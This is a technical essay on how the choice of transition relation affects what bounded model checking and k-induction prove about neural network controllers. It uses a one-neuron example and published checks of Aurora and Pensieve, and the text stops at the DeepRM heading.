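# Choosing the transition relation in bounded model checking of neural network controllers

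## The question a bounded check puts to a neural controller

Bounded model checking is a method of formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system in logic, fixes a number of steps, and has a solver search for any behaviour of that length that includes a bad state. The solver either returns such a behaviour or proves that the description allows none. Chip designers adopted the method first, and researchers have since applied it to neural network controllers. These are trained networks that repeatedly choose a system's next action, such as how fast a computer sends traffic over the Internet or how much force to apply to a cart that balances a pole.

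Kazak, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019) that a single verification query can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas testing covers only the cases that someone ran. But most verifiers for neural networks examine one decision at a time. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini class nearly all the formal tools they list as step-wise in this sense, and warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state because small errors build up. A bounded check follows the whole sequence of decisions, so it needs a description of what happens between one decision and the next.

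### The loop and its description

A controlled system runs in a loop. At each step the controller, N, takes the current state x and returns an action N(x). The environment, meaning everything else that affects the next state, responds to the action with a new state x', which becomes the controller's next input.

A very small system is enough to show the parts. Its state is one number x between 0 and 4, and it starts at 0. Its controller has a single neuron:

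N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU is the most common building block of such networks. It returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. So the controller's action is +1 as long as x is at most 1, and 2 − x after that. The environment adds the action to the state, along with a disturbance d that can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5:

x' = x + N(x) + d

To check a system like this one, the user supplies four things. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, set them out for their tool whiRL, which verifies controllers in computer networks and similar systems. There is a state space, usually an upper and a lower bound on each input of the network; in the small system it is the interval [0, 4]. A formula I(x) holds for the states in which the system may start, here x = 0. The transition relation T(x, x') holds when x' can follow x in one step. For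 the small system it can be exact:

−0.5 ≤ x' − x − N(x) ≤ 0.5

Finally, a formula B(x) defines the bad states. Suppose one requirement makes every state with x ≥ 3 bad, and a stricter one makes every state with x ≥ 2.4 bad.

### The safety query

From these parts whiRL builds a safety query of depth k:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

A bounded check determines whether there are k states such that the first is an initial state, the transition relation T allows each step from one to the next, and at least one state is bad. A sequence that meets the first two conditions is a run, and a run that contains a bad state is a violating run. If a violating run exists, the solver returns SAT, for satisfiable, and gives its states as a counterexample. If none exists, the solver returns UNSAT, and the property passes at depth k.

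In *Reinfier*, a later tool that builds on whiRL, the same query is written as an implication. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives the formula: for every sequence of k states, if the first state is initial and T holds for each consecutive pair, then the desired property holds at every step. The two forms are equivalent, since the implication fails exactly when a violating run exists. But the implication shows more clearly that T is one of the assumptions, so the solver does not check any step that T excludes.

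For the small system, pencil and paper give the answers. While x is at most 1, the next state is x + 1 + d. Once x is at least 1, the sum x + N(x) equals 2 whatever x is, and the next state is 2 + d. Starting from 0, the system can therefore reach these values:

| State in the run | Values the real system can take |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| x₃ | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| x₄ and every later state | 1.5 to 2.5 |

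The last row also holds for all later steps, because every value from 1.5 to 2.5 leads to another value in that interval. No run reaches 3, so the query for x ≥ 3 returns UNSAT at every depth. The stricter requirement fails, because at depth 3 the solver can return the run 0, 1, 2.5, with a disturbance of 0 in the first step and 0.5 in the second.

The stricter requirement passes at depth 2 because x₂ cannot exceed 1.5. A pass at depth k rules out only violations that appear within k states, so a longer run may still contain one. In *Bounded Model Checking*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) describe the usual practice of raising k until a violation turns up, the problem becomes intractable, or k reaches a bound beyond which nothing new can appear. They add that in most realistic cases the method cannot prove the absence of errors. The small system is an exception because its reachable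 values settle into an interval that can be computed by hand.

In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) automate that kind of computation for a network that keeps a pendulum upright. Their program computes the exact set of states reachable after one step, checks it for unsafe states, and uses it as the starting set for the next step. If the new set ever lies inside the safe set of initial states, the controller is safe for all time in that model.

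### How k steps become one network

whiRL takes another route and hands the whole query to Marabou, an existing verifier for neural networks. Marabou accepts a network, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and looks for an input that satisfies both. It has no notion of time. whiRL therefore makes k copies of the controller and sets them side by side as a single larger network with k times as many inputs and outputs. Each block of inputs stands for one state of the run. The condition P requires the first block to satisfy I and each later block to follow from the one before it according to T. The condition Q requires at least one bad state. P has to mention outputs as well as inputs, because the next state depends on the action.

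Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and one output. When the output is positive, the environment raises both inputs by at most 1/2. Otherwise, it lowers them by at most 1/2. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and the output must stay below 10. At k = 3, the combined network has six inputs and three outputs, and Q holds when at least one of the three outputs is 10 or more.

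Unrolling a controller in this way makes the verification problem larger. Each ReLU is either positive or not, so a network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and the solver may have to work through all of them. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest instances. With k copies of the network there are kn neurons, and Eliyahu and colleagues put the worst case at 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora, a controller for Internet traffic that they examine, has 48 neurons, so one decision gives at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations and three consecutive decisions give at most about 2 × 10⁴³.

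These figures are upper bounds, and solvers often rule out most combinations quickly. In the small system at k = 3, there are three ReLUs and eight combinations. The first ReLU is settled because x₁ = 0. The third does not affect the answer, because B concerns the state x₃ and not the action that follows it. This leaves two cases, one where x₂ is at most 1 and x₃ = x₂ + 1 + d, and one where x₂ is at least 1 and x₃ = 2 + d. In both, x₃ is at most 2.5. But the upper bound matters in practice. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still name scalability as the central obstacle to verifying neural controllers with nonlinear dynamics.

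### From circuits to neural controllers

The method dates from 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed it for finite state machines such as digital circuits. Earlier tools stored sets of states in binary decision diagrams, a data structure that could outgrow the available memory. The new idea was to write all behaviours up to a given length as one Boolean formula and pass it to a general-purpose satisfiability solver. Their opening example is a register of three bits that should be empty after three shifts, with a planted error that feeds in a 1 where a 0 belongs. Three short equations make up T. The authors write them out twice to link three states, and the solver finds a run in which the register never empties. (They count steps where whiRL counts states, so their k = 2 is whiRL's k = 3.)

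For a circuit, T comes from the circuit's own description. A controller that acts on the physical world has no such description of its surroundings. In an early attempt, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Differential equations govern the cart and the pole, but the solver they used, iSAT3, did not support differential equations. So they took the numerical routine used to train the network, which advances the physics by 20 milliseconds at a time, and translated it into constraints. Writing out the ten passes of the routine's inner loop produced more than 400 constraints.

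Within a 900-second limit, the solver could check a simple property for three steps with this encoding and a harder one for two. Scheibler and colleagues then built the network and the physics into the solver as dedicated functions, which removed the separate variables for intermediate quantities. The solver could then check the simple property for 500 steps in 75 seconds. They still wrote that only rather small depths and very basic safety properties were within reach.

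Kazak and colleagues brought the method to networked systems in 2019 with a tool named Verily, which handles controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). Their query is the one given above, with a set E(x) of possible successors in place of T. They found that runs of two states were often sufficient to expose a violation. With whiRL, a 2021 tool from an overlapping group of authors, the user must write T as a set of constraints.

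### Why T is mostly about the environment

Eliyahu and colleagues regard T as the most complex to define of the four things the user supplies. T contains both the controller and the environment, which present very different problems.

The engineer has the controller's complete definition, which is a finite sequence of arithmetic operations. If t is the input of a ReLU and r its output, then either t > 0 and r = t, or t ≤ 0 and r = 0. A solver can use this condition directly, and it describes the ReLU exactly. As Sotoudeh and Thakur explain, the other common layers are also piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs divide into finitely many regions, and on each region the layer is a linear function plus a constant. Chaining such layers gives another piecewise-linear function, so the whole network has an exact encoding. Some networks, such as the cart-pole controller, contain smooth functions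 instead, which most network verifiers cannot encode exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the smooth function in their pendulum controller with a clipped straight line. This allows an exact encoding, but of a slightly different controller.

There is no such guarantee for the environment, whose response is usually not a function of the action. When a traffic controller chooses a sending rate, the delays and losses that follow depend on other people's traffic, so T has to allow many next states, and someone has to decide how many. In the small system, the range of d sets this number. Its limits of ±0.5 hold by definition, but in a real system they would come from measurements or an engineer's judgement.

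A solver may be unable to represent even a fully deterministic environment exactly. Akinwande and colleagues write the next state as the current state plus the combined effect, over one time step, of the system's own dynamics, the controller and a disturbance. The small system has this form with its own dynamics set to zero. When the dynamics are nonlinear, Akinwande and colleagues bound them above and below with piecewise-linear functions. The solver then has to allow every value between the bounds, including values that the real system never takes.

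Some environments can be modeled exactly. In an affine environment, the next state is a linear function of state and action plus a constant. *BernBRS* (2026) describes how to merge a controller and such an environment into a single network over many steps. Extra neurons carry the state between steps, and the merged network equals the loop exactly on the chosen range of inputs. The guarantee covers the loop given to the solver, however, and the affine equations may only approximate nonlinear dynamics. The environment can also be a network learned from data, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explicitly allows. Encoding that network exactly does not establish how well it matches the real environment.

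In most applications, then, the controller's part of T is settled, and only the environment's part is left to choose. When they cannot be exact, Eliyahu and colleagues prefer an over-approximation, which allows extra steps, to an under-approximation, which leaves out steps that can really happen. If we under-approximate the small system by limiting d to ±0.3, no run gets past 2.3 and the stricter requirement passes, although the real system violates it. If we over-approximate it by widening d to ±1, the solver can return the run 0, 1, 3, which the real system cannot produce.

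## What a pass or a counterexample proves when the relation is inexact

One fact about the safety query explains both the false pass at ±0.3 and the false alarm at ±1, and shows which verdicts still hold for the real system.

### Adding steps can only add violating runs

If a relation T₂ allows every step that a relation T₁ allows, then every violating run of T₁ is also a violating run of T₂.

To prove this, let x₁, …, xₖ be a violating run of T₁. Its first state satisfies I and at least one of its states satisfies B, and neither condition involves the transition relation. T₁ allows each step from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, so T₂ allows it too. The sequence therefore satisfies the query for T₂.

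It follows that if T₂ has no violating run of k states, neither does T₁. Passes carry over from a larger relation to a smaller one, and counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction. The proof works because T appears in the query only as a condition that each step must meet, never under a negation. Charlton and Huth apply the same reasoning to software, where any bad behaviour of a program also appears in an over-approximating model, so if the model has none, neither does the program.

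Putting the true relation R in place of T₁ or T₂ gives the verdicts for the real system:

| Relation T | Range of d in the small system | A pass at depth k | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.5 to 0.5 | No real run of k states violates the property | The real system can produce it |
| Larger than R | −1 to 1 | No real run of k states violates the property | It may be spurious |
| Smaller than R | −0.3 to 0.3 | A real violation may exist | The real system can produce it |
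| Neither | 0 to 1 | A real violation may exist | It may be spurious |

The last row could arise from a faulty sensor that adds 0.5 to every measurement of the disturbance. The resulting T allows the run 0, 1, 3, so the requirement that x stay below 3 fails, although the real system never gets past 2.5. Now suppose another requirement is that x stay out of the range from 0.5 to 0.9. The real system can enter that range in its first step, when d is −0.5. In the faulty model, x₂ is at least 1 and every later state is at least 2, so this requirement passes at every depth.

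In the last two rows, a pass still proves that any real violation within k states uses at least one step that T excludes. The check would have found a violation that used only steps T allows. With d between −0.3 and 0.3, the pass for x ≥ 2.4 shows that a violation within k states needs at least one disturbance outside that range. An engineer who can rule out such disturbances on other grounds has then proved that no real violation occurs within k states.

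T needs to include R's steps only from states that the real system can reach, because the proof uses only the steps of the run. In the small system, T could leave out every step from states above 2.5 and every pass would still be correct.

When the model's states are coarser than the real ones, T and R cannot be compared step by step. whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL, lets the user remove input fields that seem irrelevant to a property, so that one abstract state stands for many real ones. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) defines the abstract relation so that it allows a step whenever the original relation allows one between some pair of the underlying states. Every original run then has a counterpart in the abstract model. As with any over-approximation, a pass therefore carries over to the original model, but a counterexample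 may be spurious.

Eliyahu and colleagues warn that an "overly permissive" T may produce spurious counterexamples. Yet they introduce the depth bound by writing that it still guarantees that "any counter-example that we discover is correct". This is true only if T is exact or smaller than R. It makes sense as a remark about depth, because stopping after k states can hide violations but cannot create false ones. They say that the counterexamples for their toy network are real because its T is exact.

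### Relations that allow everything or nothing

If T = true, any state can follow any other. At depth 2 or more, the solver can choose an initial state followed by a bad state, so the query is satisfiable whenever the state space contains both, however far apart they are. In the small system, every requirement fails under this relation because the state space runs up to 4.

B can also refer to the controller's action, however, and the query then checks one decision over the whole state space. A pass depends only on the network and holds in every environment, because every possible R is contained in T = true. Amir and colleagues proved such a property for DeepRM, a controller that assigns computing jobs to a cluster. When the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM always gives a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting, however busy the cluster is. This behavior is wrong when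 no resources are free, since the controller should then wait.

At the other extreme, T = false allows no step, so no run of two or more states exists and every property passes, whatever the controller does.

At depth 1 the choice of T makes no difference, because the query contains no transition:

∃ x₁ : I(x₁) ∧ B(x₁)

When every state is initial, the transition relation does not affect whether a safety property holds. Any bad state in a violating run is also an initial state, so by itself it is a violating run of length 1. If the query passes at depth 1, no relation and no greater depth can produce a safety violation. Eliyahu and colleagues make every state initial for the traffic controller Aurora, on the grounds that it should work from any starting point, so whiRL needs only one state to refute a safety property of it. Such a counterexample contains no impossible step, but it can still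 be spurious if the network's inputs never take those values together in practice, in which case the error is in I or in the bounds of the state space.

### Loops and proofs for every depth

Safety properties say that nothing bad happens. Liveness properties say that something good eventually happens, for example that a traffic controller eventually raises its sending rate if the network stays uncongested. No finite run can violate such a property simply by ending too early, so whiRL looks for a loop. If G(x) defines the good states, the query is:

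∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

The last part requires the run to return to a state it has already visited. The system could then repeat the loop forever without reaching a good state. T again appears only as a condition on each step, so the monotonicity proof still works and the table also applies to loops.

Suppose the small system must eventually reach a state with x ≥ 1. The real system always does so by its third state. But if the relation lets d be as low as −1, the disturbance can cancel the controller's first action of +1, and the solver returns the run 0, 0. An over-approximation can easily create such a counterexample, because one impossible step from a state back to itself is enough. With T = true, a liveness property fails at depth 2 if any initial state is not good, because the system can stay there.

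A pass on the loop query proves less than a pass on a safety query, even with an exact T. Eliyahu and colleagues note that an infinite run can avoid all good states without repeating a state, and that bounded model checking cannot detect such a run. For example, a system that starts at 0 and halves its distance to 1 at every step never reaches 1 or repeats a value. If x = 1 is the only good state, the loop query passes at every depth although the property is false.

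Loops are also impossible when the state contains a counter. Pensieve, a controller that chooses the resolution of streamed video, receives the number of remaining video segments as an input, and this number falls at every step. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore replace the loop by a fixed stretch of the run in which no state may be good:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

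A counterexample to a bounded liveness query shows only that the system can go without a good state from step l to step k. That is enough for Pensieve, because a short video may end before the resolution improves. The table applies to this query too.

To prove a property for runs of every length, Amir and colleagues use k-induction. Their liveness query leaves out the initial condition:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

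If this query returns UNSAT, any k consecutive states include a good one, wherever the sequence starts, so every infinite run keeps returning to good states and the liveness property holds. If it returns SAT, the result is inconclusive and the user tries a larger k. In the small system with an exact T and x ≥ 1 as the good states, the query returns SAT at k = 2 because the sequence 0, 0.5 contains no good state. At k = 3 it returns UNSAT, which proves the property for runs of any length.

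For safety, the corresponding query looks for a sequence, starting from any state, of k states that are not bad followed by a bad one. If no such sequence exists, and a bounded check finds no violation in the first k states of any run, no bad state is reachable in any number of steps. In the small system, one step is enough to prove x < 3, since every state from 0 to 4 leads to a state of at most 2.5.

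Both k-induction queries use T without negating it, so a query that is UNSAT for one relation is also UNSAT for any relation contained in it. An over-approximation therefore cannot produce a false proof, but it may prevent a proof. For example, with d between −1 and 1, the sequence 0, 0, 0, … satisfies the liveness query at every k, so the method never reaches a conclusion.

A loop without good states rules out a k-induction proof that the system eventually reaches one. Repeating the loop gives sequences of every length without a good state, so the k-induction query must return SAT for every k. Eliyahu and colleagues report a loop in which Aurora never raises its rate under excellent conditions, whereas Amir and colleagues report a k-induction proof that it eventually does. These results cannot both hold for the same network, relation and definition of a good state.

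### Depth and inexactness are separate limits

In *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, Reinhard (2024) describes bounded model checking itself as an under-approximation, because it explores only some finite beginnings of a program's executions. When T is an over-approximation, the solver also examines runs that the real system cannot take, but it still does not check any run, real or not, beyond depth k.

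Increasing k addresses only the second problem. With d between −0.3 and 0.3, the requirement x < 2.4 still wrongly passes at depth 1,000, and even by k-induction, because no state in the model leads to a value above 2.3. A proof for all depths can be wrong about liveness in the same way. Suppose the system must eventually reach x ≥ 2, and an engineer assumes that the disturbance is never negative, so d ranges from 0 to 0.5. The model reaches 2 within two steps from any state, and k-induction succeeds at k = 3. But the real system can go from 0 to 1.5 and stay there forever.

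If T is too large, checking to a greater depth can produce a false alarm where a smaller depth gave a correct pass. With d between −1 and 1, x₂ is at most 2, so the check of x < 3 passes at depth 2. At depth 3, the excess disturbance from the two steps together is enough for x to reach 3.

Conversely, an exact T does not remove the limit on depth. Removing it requires k-induction or a bound beyond which nothing new can appear, which Biere and colleagues mention. Reinhard calls such a bound a completeness threshold and characterises thresholds for simple classes of programs that traverse arrays. In the small system with its exact relation, the threshold for safety is 3, since the fourth and later states take only values that the third can take. A threshold computed for one relation may not hold for another.

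The division between larger and smaller approximations also appears in methods that approximate sets of states while keeping T exact. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations*, maintain two sequences of sets for hardware circuits. The first starts from the initial states, and each later set contains at least all successors of the one before. If these sets stay free of bad states and eventually add nothing new, the circuit is safe at every depth. The second sequence works backwards from the bad states, and each later set contains only states that can reach the previous set in one step. If one includes an initial state, a counterexample exists. They need both sequences because the larger sets cannot establish a violation. Both kinds of result are established under T, so they may be wrong if T doesn't match the circuit.

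### When the property requires a good run

The properties so far have concerned every run. An engineer may also want to know whether at least one good run exists, for example whether a controller can still reach its goal under favourable conditions. The solver then searches for a good run, and SAT now means that the property holds in the model.

The safe direction of approximation reverses when the property requires that a state be reachable. Suppose the small system should be able to reach 2.8. With d between −1 and 1, the solver returns the run 0, 1, 2.8, which the real system cannot take. An over-approximation can therefore satisfy the property with a run that isn't real. With an under-approximation, SAT is reliable but UNSAT is not. If d lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the solver can return the run 0, 1, 2.2, which the real system can also take. It finds no run to 2.4, although a real one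 exists.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, check both universal and existential properties of neural controllers. Their running example is a controller that crosses a slippery 3 × 3 grid with holes in the ice, where each move may go in the chosen direction or to the left or right of it. One of their universal specifications requires every path to avoid the holes for k steps. Their language can also express the existential property that some path reaches the goal after k steps.

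With more than one initial state, an existential property can be harder to check than a safety property. Akintunde and colleagues require a specification to hold from every initial state, but a single good run shows only that it holds from one. They therefore search for an initial state from which all paths fail, and must encode every possible response of the environment at every step. With b responses per step, the encoding for k steps grows roughly as bᵏ. For safety they need only one bad path, and the encoding grows in proportion to k and b.

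The method assumes that b is finite. One could apply it to the small system by restricting d to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. This restriction under-approximates the system, so the method could show that a good run exists but could not rule out a bad one.

A modal transition system supports both kinds of property by keeping two relations. The may relation includes every step that the real system might take, and the must relation includes only steps that it certainly can take. R lies between them. Antonik, Huth and colleagues, in *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications*, trace the idea to the late 1980s. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, uses such models to give three possible answers: true, false and unknown. The statement "every next state is good" is true if every may-step leads to a good state, false if some must-step leads to a state that is not good, and unknown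 otherwise. For whole runs, the two relations divide the work as follows:

| Property | Relation that can prove it | Relation that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is good | May | Must |
| Some run is good | Must | May |

In the small system, let the may relation use d between −1 and 1 and the must relation use d between −0.3 and 0.3. The requirement is that x stay below some limit c, at depth 3 or more. For c above 3, the may relation has no violating run, which proves the requirement. For c up to 2.3, the must relation has a violating run, which refutes it. For c above 2.3 and up to 3, the answer is unknown. The exact relation decides every value of c, and the requirement holds exactly when c is above 2.5.

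The must relation needs more care when each abstract state stands for many real ones. Divide the small system's states into low (0 to 1), middle (above 1 and up to 2) and high (above 2). A may-step from one group to another requires at least one real state in the first group to have a real step into the second, while a must-step requires every real state in the first group to have one. The step from low to high is only a may-step, because the system can go from 1 to 2.5 but cannot get past 1.5 from 0. The steps from low to middle and from middle to high are must-steps.

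The stricter condition on must-steps lets them form a run. Wherever the system enters the middle group, it can continue to the high group, so the two must-steps prove that it can get above 2 from any low state. Two may-steps would not prove this, because the first might enter the middle group at one state while the second leaves from another.

Some properties combine both kinds, such as the requirement that the system can return to a safe resting point from every reachable state. Neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation can prove this alone, because checking "every reachable state" requires the may relation and checking "can return" requires the must relation. The result of a check that uses both relations is true, false or unknown. Godefroid shows that such a check reduces to two ordinary checks and has the same complexity as an ordinary one. If the result is unknown, the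 user has to bring the two relations closer together.

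## Writing the relation for a real system

The small system's relation fits on one line because its state is a single number and its disturbance is bounded by definition. A real controller may take dozens of numbers as input, many of them records of its own past. Writing T can still follow a fixed order: choosing the state variables, tying the action to N(x), writing the bookkeeping, deciding what the environment may do, and restating everything as constraints the solver accepts. Each step can make T larger or smaller than the true relation.

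### From the system to the formula

The state has to include the controller's inputs, since the solver needs them to compute N(x), and it may have to include other variables too. For example, if a controller outputs a change to its sending rate, the new rate can be computed only if the state contains the old one. An author who leaves such a variable out should let T allow every step that is possible for some value of it, which enlarges T. Fixing the variable at a typical value instead shrinks T, because it removes steps that are possible only at other values.

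Next, T has to require that the action equals N(x) after any changes the surrounding code makes to the output, such as capping it. Without this constraint, T allows every action in every state, and the next state no longer depends on the controller. If the controller picks the option with the highest score, T also has to handle ties. If T requires the chosen option to score at least as high as every other, it allows any of the tied options, although the code would pick only one. If T requires a strictly higher score, it allows no step from a tied state.

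Bookkeeping covers the parts of the next state that follow from the current one by definition. Many network controllers read a window of recent measurements. At every step the oldest measurement drops out, the others move by one place, and a new one enters. Suppose the small system's state held the previous value p as well as the current value q, both 0 at the start. Its relation would be:

p' = q ∧ −0.5 ≤ q' − q − N(q) ≤ 0.5

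The real value never rises by more than 1.5 in one step. But if the relation omits p' = q, the solver can reach q = 2.5 in the third state, set p to 0 there, and report a rise of 2.5 that never happened. Omitting an equality only adds steps to T, but writing one with a wrong index can also exclude real steps.

Indexing mistakes are easy to make. In the toy example from Eliyahu and colleagues, the first state has inputs x₁ and x₂, the second has x₃ and x₄, and the third has x₅ and x₆, so x₃ is the next value of x₁. The printed formula relates xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, which for i = 1 are two inputs of the same state. In that line xᵢ probably stands for a whole state, although in the line before it stands for a single input. A solver given the formula as printed would check a different system.

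The new measurements come from the environment, and T usually gives each of them a range. The wider the range, the more transitions T allows. Some limits follow from a measurement's definition. For instance, the traffic controller Aurora reads a latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far, so it cannot fall below 1. A range taken from logs is riskier, because it excludes values outside those recorded. Separate ranges also let the solver combine measurements that never occur together, such as a delay that rises by one measure and falls by another.

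Most verifiers for neural networks accept only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". To encode a nonlinear law, an author can enclose it between piecewise-linear bounds, which enlarges the transition relation T, or hold one of its variables constant, which shrinks T. Replacing a curve with a nearby straight line and ignoring the error can add some transitions to T and remove others.

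### Three relations and their results

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote relations for three published controllers: Aurora, Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM. They ran whiRL on a single processor thread with these results:

| Property | Type | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 1: in excellent conditions, the rate eventually changes | Liveness | Passes for k ≤ 10 | Seconds |
| Aurora 2: in excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Liveness | Fails at k = 2 | Seconds |
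| Aurora 3: under heavy packet loss, the rate falls | Safety | Fails at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora 4: under lasting heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | Liveness | Passes for k ≤ 8 (later disputed) | Seconds for k ≤ 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6, hours for k = 7 and 8, no answer within 24 hours from k = 9 |
| Pensieve 1: with fast downloads, it eventually leaves the lowest resolution | Bounded liveness | Fails for k = 2 to 8 | Seconds at k = 2, about an hour at k = 8 |
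| Pensieve 2: with slow downloads, it eventually stops choosing higher resolutions | Bounded liveness | Passes for k = 2 to 8 | Seconds at k = 2, about an hour at k = 8 |
| DeepRM 1: with half the cluster free and five small jobs waiting, it starts one | Safety | Unclear | Seconds |
| DeepRM 2: with the whole cluster free and one large job waiting, it starts the job | Safety | Unclear | Seconds |
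| DeepRM 3 and 4: with the cluster full and five small or five large jobs waiting, it waits | Safety | Both fail at k = 1 | Seconds |

### Aurora

Aurora reads three measurements for each of its last ten sending rates, which makes 30 inputs. The measurements are the latency ratio, a sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets that arrive), and a latency gradient, which indicates whether delay is rising or falling. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. Every state is an initial state.

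Eliyahu and colleagues describe T as containing two conditions: the histories shift by one place, and the network's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry.

The shift gives nine equalities for each measurement, or 27 per step, and leaves three new numbers. A run of k states therefore has 30 + 3(k − 1) free inputs instead of 30k, which at k = 8 means 51 instead of 240. A run that returns to its first state after p steps, with p no more than 10, has even fewer, because its measurements repeat with period p and 3p numbers describe the whole run. For a loop of two states, whiRL therefore searches for histories that alternate between two values.

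The condition on the sending rate is puzzling, because none of the 30 inputs is a sending rate. The nearest is the sending ratio, which depends on how many packets the network delivers. If the code leaves the three new measurements free within their ranges, Aurora's action has no effect on the next state. In that case, if the ranges are wide enough, T is an over-approximation and its passes are sound. If the code instead forces the sending ratio to follow from the output, T may exclude real steps, and its passes prove much less. Anyone who wants to rely on those results can look for the constraint on the newest entry in the archive *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), which contains the successor tool's code and its original experiments.

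Leaving the rate out of the state also changes what counts as a loop. In the counterexample to property 2, Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until the rate reaches the minimum. If the state included the rate, each reduction would produce a new state, and the loop could close only at the minimum. With only the listed inputs in the state, the loop closes as soon as the measurements repeat.

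Property 4 took the most computing time. It applies when the sending ratio stays at 2 or more, so that at most half the packets arrive, while delay stays near its minimum. Each additional state adds only 48 neurons, and property 1 took seconds even at k = 10. Property 4 is probably slower because it allows any sending ratio from 2 upwards, which gives the solver many more cases to separate than property 1, where every ratio is exactly 1.

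The pass for property 4 appears to be wrong. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) checked the same four properties with their tool Reinfier in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, another version of *Reinfier and Reintrainer*. They reached the same verdicts on the first three properties but refuted the fourth. They attribute whiRL's pass to an incorrect encoding of the property and report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. Eliyahu and colleagues had also used these properties to judge whether Aurora was sufficiently trained, and found that Aurora satisfied property 4 after the first of seven training episodes, but that finding depends on the same encoding.

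The two tools check slightly different liveness conditions, however. whiRL searches for a loop without good states. Yang and colleagues' liveness formula assumes that no state repeats, so a counterexample is a sequence of k different states, none of them good. At k = 1, a single such state is enough, so the check for property 4 becomes the same as the check for property 3.

Their search for thresholds fits this reading. When they raised the lowest sending ratio that the property covers, properties 3 and 4 both began to hold at 50.11, where only about 2% of packets arrive. The thresholds would also match if the worst histories were constant. A sequence of different states does not by itself refute a claim about loops, so the evidence against whiRL's pass is mainly its authors' confirmation.

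Running Aurora's network on a range of constant histories, without a solver, could provide independent evidence. In a constant history, each measurement has the same value in all ten places. Yang and colleagues list only the shift as Aurora's transition relation, and under that relation a constant history can follow itself. If Aurora's output is zero or positive for one such history with a sending ratio of 2 or more and near-minimum delay, that state forms a loop and property 4 fails.

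Amir and colleagues report k-induction proofs for Aurora, one of which succeeded at k = 2 within seconds and another at k = 5 after about four and a half hours. The proofs depend on the encoding as much as the bounded results do, and one seems to contradict the counterexample to property 2. Yang and colleagues also mention "a mistake in their papers", which may mean that more than one paper is affected, so the proofs need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

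### Pensieve

Pensieve chooses a bitrate for each chunk, which is a few seconds of video. Its inputs are the number of chunks left, the bitrate of the last chunk, the seconds of video in the buffer, the download times and throughputs of recent chunks, and the sizes available for the next chunk. T shifts the download-time and throughput histories, lowers the chunk count by one (so a video's last state has no successor), and sets the last bitrate to the one the network chose. It also requires the latest throughput to reflect the size of the chosen chunk.

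No condition in this list constrains the buffer. In a real player, the buffer drains while a chunk downloads and gains four seconds when the chunk arrives. Piecewise-linear constraints can express this rule. Under T as described, the buffer can jump from nearly empty to full in one step. Allowing such jumps makes T larger, so a pass remains valid, but the counterexamples to property 1 could contain one. These counterexamples are videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which Pensieve picks the lowest resolution for every chunk after the first, although downloads are fast. An engineer can check each one by recomputing the buffer from the download times.

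T is also too small because Eliyahu and colleagues held constant one of three dependent values: chunk size, throughput and download time. They did this because chunk size is throughput multiplied by download time, and Marabou cannot encode this product of two variables. They advise designers who want a controller that is easy to verify to avoid redundant inputs of this kind.

The initial histories raise a separate doubt about property 2. A run starts when the player has downloaded one chunk, and the initial condition sets all older history entries to 0. A state counts against property 2 only if past chunks took longer than four seconds to download. If this condition covers the whole history window, it is false until real measurements have replaced all the zeros. A run that ends before then could not violate the property, whatever resolution Pensieve chose.

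The problem disappears if the condition covers only chunks that the player has downloaded. It doesn't affect property 1 either way, because 0 is less than four seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that property 2 holds and property 1 fails because Pensieve's reward heavily penalises interruptions in playback. That is plausible, but the treatment of the zeros could also produce this pattern.

### DeepRM

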